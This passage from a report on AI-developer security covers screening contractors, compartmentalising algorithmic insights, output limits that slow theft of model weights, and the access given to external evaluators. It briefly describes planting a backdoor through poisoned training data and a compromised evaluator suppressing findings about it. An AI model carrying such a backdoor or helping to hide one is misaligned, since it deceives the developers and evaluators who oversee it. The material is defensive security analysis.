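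Employers can also catch an impostor when they issue a laptop. Fisch and colleagues recommend sending it only to the address on the worker's identity document and having the worker read out its serial number on arrival. A facilitator who runs a laptop farm can pass both checks if the forged document shows his address. Welling and colleagues suggest that the worker collect the laptop in person from a member of the team, which is harder to fake, particularly if the same colleague later sees the worker on a call about the work. For a role with access to code or weights, the level of access justifies the travel cost.

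### Check history and conflicts of interest

Once a person's identity is confirmed, a background check can show whether their account of their life is true. A commercial check typically covers criminal convictions, past employers, qualifications and sanctions lists, and sometimes debts. American law requires a company to get the worker's written permission before buying such a report. Record systems differ between countries, so a clean result may only mean that there was little to search. Fisch and colleagues advise contacting employers and universities directly rather than through contact details the candidate supplies, since an accomplice may answer.

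A background check can catch an invented career, a concealed dismissal for theft or an undisclosed tie to a foreign government. It rarely catches someone whom a hostile intelligence service recruits later. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders turned after joining, as Fuchs did, and that infiltration is less common. But their claim covers all kinds of insiders, including fraudsters, and known cases may undercount infiltrators because they are better at avoiding discovery. The North Korean scheme has also made it far easier to place an infiltrator than it was when most of the known cases occurred. A developer that hires remotely should not assume that infiltration is still the less common threat.

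Screeners check for current conflicts of interest, such as a second job, a stake in a competitor, foreign research money or relatives whom a hostile state could threaten. Starting at ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require staff with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose all relationships that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion. Their requirement covers staff, but an academic partner may have more such ties than any employee and more innocent reasons for them.

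These questions depend on honest answers, so people need to be able to disclose a tie without expecting to lose the work. If a contractor loses a contract for mentioning a brother in Shanghai, the next person with family there will keep quiet, and will not tell the developer if the police visit those relatives. Someone who has disclosed a tie and kept the job has a reason to report pressure. The disclosure may justify narrower access or a named contact in the security team, but only occasionally a refusal.

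### Look behind the firm

Checks on individuals do little good if a hostile intelligence service controls the company that supplies them. The developer also needs to find out who ultimately owns the firm, who finances it, who its other customers are, where its staff work and which other firms it uses. American officials call the problem *foreign ownership, control or influence* (FOCI) and have guidelines for assessing it in companies that do classified work. RAND recommends using these guidelines at SL4 to decide which of a developer's investors to vet. The same questions apply to a data supplier that has just taken money from an unfamiliar fund.

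This step can catch shell companies such as those in the Wang case. A request for payroll tax records, a visit to the office or a call to an earlier client would have exposed them. It can also uncover an owner the supplier did not mention, although company registers may name only a nominee who holds the shares for somebody else. It is much weaker against a real business whose owner secretly cooperates with an intelligence service, because the accounts, staff and customers are genuine.

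RAND asks for a security review of every new vendor and supplier starting at SL2. At SL3, any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material has to match the developer's level of security. Few small suppliers could meet that standard alone. A developer that wants to keep a small supplier may have to provide its laptops and accounts, or give it work that does not involve sensitive material.

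### Bind subcontractors to the same checks

A supplier that passes every test may subcontract the work to a firm that nobody has examined. Thiergart and colleagues propose making suppliers pass the security requirements on to their subcontractors, and keeping a list of approved bidders. The contract should require the supplier to name every firm and person who will do the work, and to ask before replacing any of them. Without the rule on replacements, one person can pass the identity check and another can take over the account. The contract should also require the supplier to report a change of owner, and let the developer inspect the supplier's checks and remove a worker immediately.

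The FBI's 2025 warning tells companies to verify that staffing firms have robust hiring practices and to audit those practices routinely. Fisch and colleagues suggest using well-known recruiting agencies. That may exclude front companies, but it does not replace an audit, because North Korean workers in the Chapman scheme often got their jobs through staffing companies.

The case of US Investigations Services (USIS) shows why the audit matters. In 1996 the US government turned its background investigation branch into this private company, which later carried out a large share of the checks for federal security clearances. USIS employee Blake Percival later sued the company on the government's behalf. The Justice Department joined the case and alleged in 2014 that between 2008 and 2012 USIS had submitted at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of its total, without the quality review its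 contract required. The department said the company did this to meet revenue targets, and staff reportedly called it "dumping" or "flushing". In 2015 USIS's parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million in payments it claimed from the government, and no court ruled on the allegations.

USIS skipped the final review, so the figure does not mean that 665,000 people went unchecked. The company had carried out the most recent check on Snowden and an earlier one on Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. Nobody has shown that a proper review would have changed the outcome in either case. The arrangement was still bad, because USIS was paid to finish files and the customer could not easily see whether it had finished them properly.

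A developer can find this kind of neglect with a small random sample. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one compromise gives the sample size, with the share of skipped checks in place of 0.1%. If a supplier skips the check for 40% of its workers, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If it skips 5%, a sample of ten will include one only about 40% of the time, and the developer would need to sample about 60 workers to reach 95%. The developer has to repeat the checks itself, by telephoning the former employer or meeting the worker, because a file can look complete even when the supplier skipped the check.

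Contract terms work better against careless suppliers than dishonest ones, and they do not bind people who have no contract. A staffing agreement would not have covered Jia Tan, the volunteer who planted the backdoor in XZ Utils.

### Repeat the checks

A single check can't catch later changes in a person or firm. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The American government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, but now it continuously searches many records about them.

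For outsiders, the cheapest checks to repeat may also be the most useful. An unannounced video call, or a meeting at the next project review, can show whether the person who passed the identity check is still doing the work. The developer can compare bank details and addresses with the originals, ask again about other jobs, and look up the supplier's owners after each funding round. These steps catch substitutions, takeovers and new conflicts of interest. If an intelligence service recruits someone after the first screening, they detect it only if the recruitment leaves a trace, such as sudden wealth or a new business partner, which the service will try to avoid.

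As far as privacy law allows, developers should also keep the delivery addresses, bank details and work samples of rejected applicants and dismissed workers, and compare them with those of new applicants. Welling and colleagues warn that North Korean workers whom a company has dismissed often return under new names, with CVs that fit its vacancies suspiciously well because they know its systems. Developers should share these records with their staffing agencies too, or the same worker could return through one of them.

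### Commercial checks and government clearances

A private company can buy a background check but not a security clearance, and in the United States neither a person nor a company can simply apply for one. A company must have work that requires secret information and be sponsored by a government agency or by a contractor that already holds a clearance. An individual normally has to be an American citizen. Investigators can then search government files and interview people who know the applicant. Officials judge the results by published criteria, including foreign influence, debts, drug use and earlier mishandling of protected information. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, summarises these criteria for applicants.

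RAND's two studies introduce the checks at different levels.

| Level | Checks on people | Checks on firms |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | No background checks | Security review of new vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 and ISL3 | Background checks on all employees; screening of new hires in relevant roles by commercial or government services | Suppliers with possible access to sensitive material match the developer's security |
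| SL4 and ISL4 | For direct access to weights, a programme equal to the one for people who handle American nuclear weapons; disclosure of relationships | Vetting of investors |
| SL5 and ISL5 | For specific insights, clearance under a single national system or an equivalent check | Only extremely reliable providers of software and hardware; separate suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

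RAND's rule on background checks at Security Level 3 (SL3) refers to employees. A developer that applies it literally can skip the checks for every engineer supplied by an agency, although the rule that suppliers must match the developer's security implies the same checks for them. Ordinary background checks are an SL3 measure, and SL3 does not cover insiders who work for a state.

A company may not be able to build an adequate substitute for clearance. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the strongest feasible private approximation, but leave open whether private vetting can be sufficient at SL5 without government help. A company cannot search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's old friend works for a foreign service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI companies employ facility security officers who understand clearances,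 and that the US government's AI Security Center give companies usable intelligence about insider threats. This intelligence would help with outsiders who can never hold a clearance.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call security clearance a more direct but still imperfect defence against planted agents, and Boyce, Snowden and Hanssen all held clearances. Clearance does reduce the number of suitable candidates a hostile service can choose from, and it gives the government legal means to keep watching the people who hold it.

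### Why an accurate check can still fail

A test that is right most of the time may still be a poor way to decide who gets access, because of the *base rate*, the share of hostile agents among all the people checked. The US National Research Council worked through this problem in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study of the machine that records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions.

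The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen innocent person 90% of the time. The council considered this more accurate than the evidence for real security screening supported. Whoever runs the test has to choose a threshold, the score at which a person fails.

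| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient, to spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails only 16% of the innocent. But there are so many innocent people that they make up nearly everyone who fails:

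P(spy | fail) = 8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%

About 200 innocent people fail for each spy who does. An employer that dismissed everyone who failed would lose a sixth of its workforce and still have two spies. With the lenient threshold, about one in 20 people who fail is a spy, but most of the spies pass. Spies then make up 0.08% of those who pass, compared with 0.10% of everyone tested, so the employer has learned almost nothing about the people it keeps.

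The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed two polygraph tests during that time. American law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on staff or applicants, but the same arithmetic applies to credit checks, interviews and software that scores people for risk.

Adding a second test reduces false accusations but lets more spies through. Suppose that everyone who fails the strict test takes another that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. On average, about six of the ten spies and about 256 innocent people would fail both tests. False accusations would fall by more than four-fifths, but the number of missed spies would double from two to four. In practice, the two tests' errors are seldom unrelated. For example, a well-prepared life story may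 help a trained agent pass both an interview and a records check.

Identity proofing suffers less from this problem because impostors can be much more common among applicants for remote jobs than spies are among staff. If one applicant in 50 were an impostor (an invented figure), 9% of the alarms from a test with the strict polygraph's error rates would be correct, instead of 0.5%. A good identity check should also make fewer mistakes, and an honest person can usually clear one up by appearing with a passport, while a suspicion of future disloyalty is harder to clear up.

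A weak test can still be useful if the consequences of failing it are mild. A developer might respond to an ambiguous result with another interview or less access for the first few months, which an innocent worker can tolerate. The developer should treat a pass only as permission to start work under the normal limits, since two spies passed even the strict test.

### The dispute over nationality

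Some security officials would exclude nationals of hostile states from sensitive work altogether, for serious reasons. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and RAND cites reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles on an unparalleled scale. Linwei Ding, who stole Google's trade secrets, is a Chinese national. For ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights to people cleared by a single country and end routine sharing with foreign nationals.

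Nobody knows the real rates of compromise, but invented figures can illustrate both the benefit and the harm of excluding people from a hostile state. Suppose that 400 of a developer's 2,000 outsiders come from such a state and that 0.5% of them will be compromised, compared with 0.1% of the other 1,600. The expected number of compromises is then 2.0 in the smaller group and 1.6 in the larger. Excluding the smaller group would remove more than half of the risk, but 398 of the 400 people excluded would have done nothing wrong. The benefit would also shrink if the hostile state's intelligence service then targeted the others.

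American law restricts such exclusions. Welling and colleagues explain that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment decisions based on national origin, and that the Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits discrimination based on citizenship status. They advise against "U.S. citizen only" requirements without a legal basis, and against demanding more documents from people who seem foreign. Exceptions include cases where a law or government contract requires citizenship, and export rules may require a company to get a licence before showing certain technology to a foreign national. A developer cannot safely ask its suppliers to exclude people either, because under 1997 guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a staffing firm is liable if it honours a client's discriminatory request. Other countries have their own rules, so a developer with contractors abroad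 needs local advice.

Excluding foreigners would also deprive the field of many of its best people. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers working in the United States, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in America. Exclusion can even strengthen a rival country. The Chinese-born rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and left for China in 1955, where he led its missile development.

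A citizens-only rule still leaves a serious risk. Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Boyce, Greenglass and Hall were all Americans, as were the people who ran the laptop farms for North Korea. These cases do not prove that nationality is irrelevant, because most of the spies held jobs that were open almost only to citizens.

The strongest objection to screening by nationality is that it doesn't measure how exposed someone is to pressure from a hostile state. Such states apply pressure through relatives, property, debts and travel, so a naturalised American whose parents live in Beijing is as exposed as a Chinese colleague whose parents live there. A Chinese national whose family has emigrated may be less exposed than either. Welling and colleagues recommend checks that depend on the role, apply to everyone in it and rely on objective signs such as mismatched documents or unexplained locations. Questions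 about foreign ties can follow the same rules, but a lawyer should review them because they can affect some national groups more than others. This approach will miss some people whom a nationality ban would have stopped, but it also covers citizens, whom a ban would ignore, and gives foreign workers less reason to hide their ties.

### What AI developers disclose

No leading AI developer appears to have published a detailed account of how it screens contractors. OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, but it states that contributors do not necessarily endorse its contents. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that none of this was public. If the estimate was right,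 many of them were only then reaching the level at which RAND expects background checks on every employee.

Some secrecy about screening is reasonable, since a hostile intelligence service could use a full list of checks to prepare its agents. A developer could still disclose what share of its outsiders go through each level of screening, whether that share includes subcontractors' workers, who carries out the checks, and how often it repeats a sample of them. This information would help a spy very little, and customers and regulators could use it to compare developers.

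## Limiting what each outsider can reach

No screening process catches everyone, so a developer has to assume that some outsider with valid access will eventually work for a hostile intelligence service. The usual way to limit what that person can steal or alter is to divide information into compartments, as the Manhattan Project did in its production plants.

A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but algorithmic insights are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who disagreed about many security measures but strongly agreed that protecting insights depends on compartmentalizing them.

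### How to build a compartment

The developer first lists what needs protection and where it is. From ISL3 onward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for a document that records each compartment's purpose, the kinds of insight it may hold, and the systems and code stores that belong to it. This document covers only secrets, so a developer that also worries about sabotage should list whatever would do harm if someone changed it, such as post-training data and safety filters.

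The next step is to draw boundaries, which can depend on who needs the information and what form it takes, with tighter limits around techniques that are easy to pass on or will stay useful for a long time. A company might separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, or current products from research plans. A boundary is of little use if people on one side can work out what is on the other, as Fuchs did with the gaseous diffusion plant.

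Each compartment then needs a list of named people. Someone has to approve every addition, and the security team regularly compares the list with active accounts and door passes. The compartment also gets a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, so a contractor who sees the word in a work request learns only that the compartment exists. For weights, RAND's limits at SL3 allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them.

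A compartment only works if the company's computers enforce its access list. Removing a name from the list should automatically end that person's access to every connected system. The same permissions have to apply to AI assistants that search internal files. In October 2026 US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No court has ruled on the charge. According to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Alfozan was an employee, but an agency engineer with the same tool could run the same search.

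People in different compartments still need each other's results, so the developer also has to control transfers between them. The team that owns the information sends only the answer the other team needs, and the system records that answer.

Finally, outsiders' access has to end when they leave. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require a formal exit procedure for contractors as well as staff. The developer promptly closes their accounts and door passes, takes back devices, and has them confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts. The experts considered former employees a risk even among amateur attackers (OC1), because exploiting a forgotten account takes little skill.

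### One question at each level of protection

Compartments become stricter from ISL2 to ISL5. At ISL2 they are informal, and managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds named compartments, software-enforced access lists and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, and nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. At ISL5 the most sensitive compartments have separate staff, sites and suppliers.

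Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented company. One of its teams has developed a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which training data to collect next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker with her account gets |
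|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files, as any employee can | The full recipe and other teams' insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | Someone inside the recipe's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer | The same, but requests to many compartments would raise an alarm |
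| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker | The same, but a leaked copy would point to her |
| ISL5 | An office that cannot see the technical content passes on her question, and staff carry the checked answer over by hand | The same, with no digital route to the other compartment |

The largest improvement comes at ISL2, which is also among the cheapest levels. An attacker who has only Dr Chen's account gets much the same material at ISL2 as at the levels above it. The higher levels protect against attackers who can do more. At ISL2, a persuasive insider might talk the team leader into sending the whole recipe, and an administrator could open the file. At ISL4, even someone who controls every server in Dr Chen's compartment cannot read the recipe, because it is encrypted with keys kept elsewhere. At ISL5, a hostile intelligence service would need a separate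 operation for each compartment it wanted to reach.

None of the levels protects what Dr Chen herself works on. The example is also invented, so it illustrates the design but is not evidence of how well real companies carry it out.

### What developers do now

OpenAI seems to have protected part of its code much as the ISL1 row describes. Five people familiar with the company told reporters that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all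 its code nor any model weights.

Hacktron AI, a security company, said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through those accounts, they reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

OpenAI had tightened access to some projects by mid-2025. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes a system called "information tenting", in which only people formally admitted to a project can see or discuss it, and some work takes place on offline computers. Citing the Financial Times, Wilkins adds in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them.

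These accounts are compatible if OpenAI strictly protects selected projects but leaves a large area open to most technical staff. That shared area can still hold valuable material. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the company said he had reached only chat channels open to all its staff. It is unclear how much of the shared code is open to engineers hired through agencies. OpenAI has since assigned more people to security, and one person told reporters that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

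### A contractor from the first day to the last

If a staffing agency sends an engineer for six months to repair a tool that processes training data, the developer should give her a *managed device*, a laptop that the developer's security team configures and can lock remotely. From ISL3 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban personal devices from all work with insights. A managed laptop keeps the developer's files off a machine that the engineer may also use for other clients. It does not prove who is typing, as the laptop farms showed.

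The engineer should have no *standing access*, meaning permission that stays in force when she isn't using it. At ISL3, administrators receive extra permissions only for a specific task, and these expire automatically. RAND also rules out permanent access to weights at SL3. A developer could reasonably apply the same rule to outsiders whenever they work with anything sensitive. The engineer would open a task, receive login credentials that last a few hours, and have to request new ones the next day.

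Short-lived credentials work better against thieves than against recruited insiders. Intruders got into the US Office of Personnel Management with a contractor's login that remained useful to them for months. If each login had expired the same evening, they would have had to keep stealing new ones. An engineer recruited by a hostile service can request new credentials like anyone else, but only while she has an open task, and each request leaves a record of what she wanted and why.

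Developers should also give unreleased models addresses that nobody can guess. In the Mythos case, the users reportedly found the model using what they knew about Anthropic's earlier arrangements. An address with 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess. But the address can still leak through a screenshot or a log file, so the system also has to check whether each user may open that particular model, rather than accept any contractor login.

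The developer should set an end date when it grants a contract engineer access, and only one of its own employees should be able to extend that access. Otherwise it depends on the staffing agency to report that she has left, and the agency may have moved her to another client weeks earlier. On her last day, the developer should close her accounts, cancel any access keys she created for automated programs, change any passwords she shared and remove her from chat groups. The next morning, someone should check that her old credentials no longer work. The same procedure should apply when she moves to another project, because people otherwise accumulate permissions with each project. Removing her access cannot erase what she remembers, which is a reason to show her as little as possible from the start.

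### Using weights without being able to copy them

Some outsiders need to work with a model's weights, for instance to make the model run faster. At SL3, RAND requires everyone who does so to use an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. The interface might offer only a few functions that the security team has checked, or it might let people run any code but limit how much data they can take out. It might also be an isolated room where people can work freely but cannot bring in or remove electronic storage.

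In RAND's example of the second option, there are 50 approved researchers, and each can take out one gigabyte a month. One person would need more than 80 years to copy a model of one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. But a thief may need much less than the full weights, because a compressed or partial copy can still work well, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one. At a tenth of the size, one person could copy the model in just over eight years, and 50 people working together could do it in two months.

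A hostile service that controlled the firm supplying all 50 people, or the system that manages their accounts, could coordinate them in this way. RAND also suggests limiting everyone's combined yearly output to less than 1% of the size of the weights. The same theft would then take at least ten years, however many people took part, so a limit on the total is much safer than individual allowances alone. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very effective and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would do little good and a lot of harm.

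Cloud companies are a special case because they run the machines that store the weights. At SL4 and above, RAND calls for *confidential computing*, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. The experts overwhelmingly considered it a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet think it was ready for everyday use.

### Forty contractors and eight compartments

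Invented figures can show what compartments achieve. Suppose that a developer has 40 contractors and eight compartments, and that each contractor independently has a 1% chance of being compromised during a year. If every contractor can see everything, the chance that a given compartment is exposed is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If each contractor works in only one compartment, with five people in each, the chance falls to

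1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

Compartments limit how much the developer loses to a penetration but do not prevent one. When each outsider can see only one of eight compartments, the average number exposed in a year falls from 2.6 to 0.4. The chance that a hostile service compromises at least one of the 40 outsiders is still 33%, although a service may try less hard to recruit someone who can see only an eighth of the material.

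Small exceptions quickly reduce the benefit of compartments. If each contractor needs access to two of the eight, each compartment has ten people and its chance of exposure nearly doubles, to about 10%. If the developer adds one administrator who can open all eight and who also has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing everything at once is at least 1%. Without that administrator, losing all eight would require a separate compromise in every compartment, which is extremely unlikely if the compromises are independent.

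The 40 contractors may not be independent if one agency supplies them all, since whoever controls the agency could place someone in every compartment. This is one reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want separate suppliers for the most sensitive compartments at ISL5. At lower levels, a developer can at least count the compartments each supplier and administrator can reach. It can also put fewer people in the compartment that matters most. With two contractors there instead of five, the chance of exposure is about 2%.

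### What compartments cost

The most obvious drawback of these limits is that they slow work down. In the invented example, Dr Chen could get her answer in minutes at a company without compartments, but at ISL4 someone has to write a summary and two people have to approve it. City AM reports that OpenAI's tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but doesn't say by how much. Competition makes even small delays unwelcome. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

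Teams that can't see each other's work may also solve the same problem twice. Failed experiments are especially easy to repeat, because teams are more likely to share successes than failures. Each repetition can use a lot of expensive computing power.

Compartments that protect a developer against theft can also make sabotage harder to detect. Suppose a contractor has poisoned some training examples. The data team sees examples that look harmless, and the testing team sees a model that occasionally writes insecure code. Neither team can connect the two alone, though someone who saw both might. To reduce this risk, a developer can let a small group of its own staff examine a model together with its training data when something looks wrong, and withdraw their access afterwards.

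Secrecy can also protect wrongdoing, or at least make it harder to tell a leak from a warning. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it suspected of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. The three had raised concerns internally that new designs might make AI systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. They dispute this and say the company never told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

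Whoever is right, the designs were both a valuable trade secret and relevant to safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings between developers and their evaluators describes the same overlap in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. Developers therefore need a way for people inside a compartment to report a problem without breaking its rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected reporting of security concerns at ISL2, but refer only to staff. Contractors need the same protection, since an agency can replace someone who complains. The person who receives complaints needs access to a compartment only when a complaint concerns it.

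Most outsiders can work fairly well with restricted access. A data labeller or an agency engineer usually has a defined task and seldom needs to combine ideas from across the company, though researchers and some academic partners often do. A developer reluctant to restrict its own research staff's access can therefore start with its contractors, but this will protect much less if a contractor can still read the staff's shared channels.

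### How much has to meet the highest levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies can reach ISL3 with measures that defence contractors already use. ISL4 would change daily work much more. The most sensitive systems would have no connection to the internet, and developers working with sensitive insights could not use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. Staff could work remotely only from a few approved offices, would need permission for some foreign travel, and would be searched when they left secure rooms. Many contractors work from home for several clients, and few of them could continue to do so under these rules.

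At ISL5, staff could not work on insights from remote offices, even approved ones. Anyone in one of the most sensitive compartments could not belong to another, which is particularly awkward in AI research because new methods often combine ideas from several areas. Some staff might have to live on or beside the site. Security rules would still apply even when a critical system had failed and an outside specialist could repair it. Suitable buildings can take years to construct and approve, so a developer that may need them has to start long before it is sure it will.

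Companies may also need government help. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest giving AI developers more access to government programmes that vet people and test defences with simulated attacks. They also warn that very strict security requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

The usual reply to these objections is that only a few assets need the highest levels. The rules allow for this, since ISL5 reserves its strictest separation for the most sensitive compartments, and a developer may protect its weights more strongly than its insights. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strong measures were expensive but necessary for some purposes, though they disagreed about which secrets were worth the expense.

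The reply is convincing for weights, which a developer can identify and keep in a few places. But RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access to them. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

This reply is weaker for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a developer may not be able to rely on protecting only a few of its most valuable secrets, because important insights are so easy to share. A team may also discuss a new method freely for months before anyone realises how valuable it is, and by then it would be too late to restrict access. A developer can reduce this problem by restricting new research to the team that produces it until someone has judged its value. Outsiders would then see a method only after the developer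 had decided that they needed it.

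## Giving external evaluators access

A data labeller can do good work with very little access, but a developer hires an external evaluator to find problems it has missed. If the developer chooses every file the evaluator sees, the evaluator will mostly find problems the developer already suspects. The developer also can't drop an evaluator as freely as it could another supplier, because if it does so after an unfavourable assessment, other evaluators learn to be careful about what they write. Because good evaluators are scarce, several developers share their secrets with the same few.

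External evaluators used to have limited access. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, ran trial evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that these were not audits. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to publish its findings and too little access for a proper evaluation. By June 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them.

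### What each form of access allows

With deeper access, an evaluator can test more, and a hostile service that compromises the evaluator can take more.

| Form of access | What the evaluator can test | What a compromised evaluator could take | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface to an unreleased model | Abilities and behaviour with safeguards on | Early use of the model; its answers, as training data for a rival model | Named accounts, spending limits, expiry dates |
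| Model with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards | Help that the public version refuses to give, for example with cyberattacks | Very few users, approved devices, isolated test systems |
| Internal records and reasoning traces | Whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims | Training methods, known weaknesses, release plans | Managed laptops, redaction, a separate team for each developer |
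| Weights, on the developer's premises or in a secured computing environment | What happens inside the model; whether further training removes its safeguards | The model itself, if nothing limits the output | Output limits, no storage devices, two people present |
| Staff embedded in the company | Whether the developer follows its own rules; problems nobody thought to ask about | Algorithmic insights from code and conversation; knowledge of which employees a service might recruit | Screening, managed laptops, compartments, a waiting period before work for a rival |

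When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR used an API, an interface that lets one organisation's programs send requests to another's, so the weights stayed with OpenAI. A thief with METR's login could have used the model until OpenAI closed the account, but could not have copied it.

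An ordinary test cannot distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it and refuses to share it, so SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training. A hostile service would want such a version for the same reason. The developer could record every request to detect misuse, but then it would also have the evaluator's test questions and could train the next model to answer them well. One solution is to encrypt the records so that the developer and the evaluator can open them only together, which they would do if either suspected misuse.

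Internal records let an evaluator check the developer's reasoning as well as the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, lists the private evidence METR used: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A few pages of such records can reveal more about how a developer works than months of using its model, and they are far easier to smuggle out than the model's weights.

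Evaluators who study a model's internal workings need its weights, or at least the numbers the model computes as it processes each word. A limit on output leaves ample room for their findings but very little for these numbers. RAND's example of one gigabyte a month is enough for well over 100 million words of plain text. But if a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every *token*, or piece of a word, one gigabyte holds the numbers for only 500 tokens, less than a page of text. These evaluators therefore have to do their analysis where the weights are and take out only the results. The developer has to give them enough computing power and time for this.

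A hostile intelligence service that controlled an evaluator could falsify results as well as steal from the developer. It could suppress a finding, for example to protect a backdoor it had planted through a data contractor, or invent an alarming result to delay a release. Restricting access does not prevent false results, but a second evaluator who repeats a random sample of the tests may expose them.

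### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much deeper access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer and can follow its research as it happens. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised them "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but, according to Reuters, did not specify how the evaluations should work.

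Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch story, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

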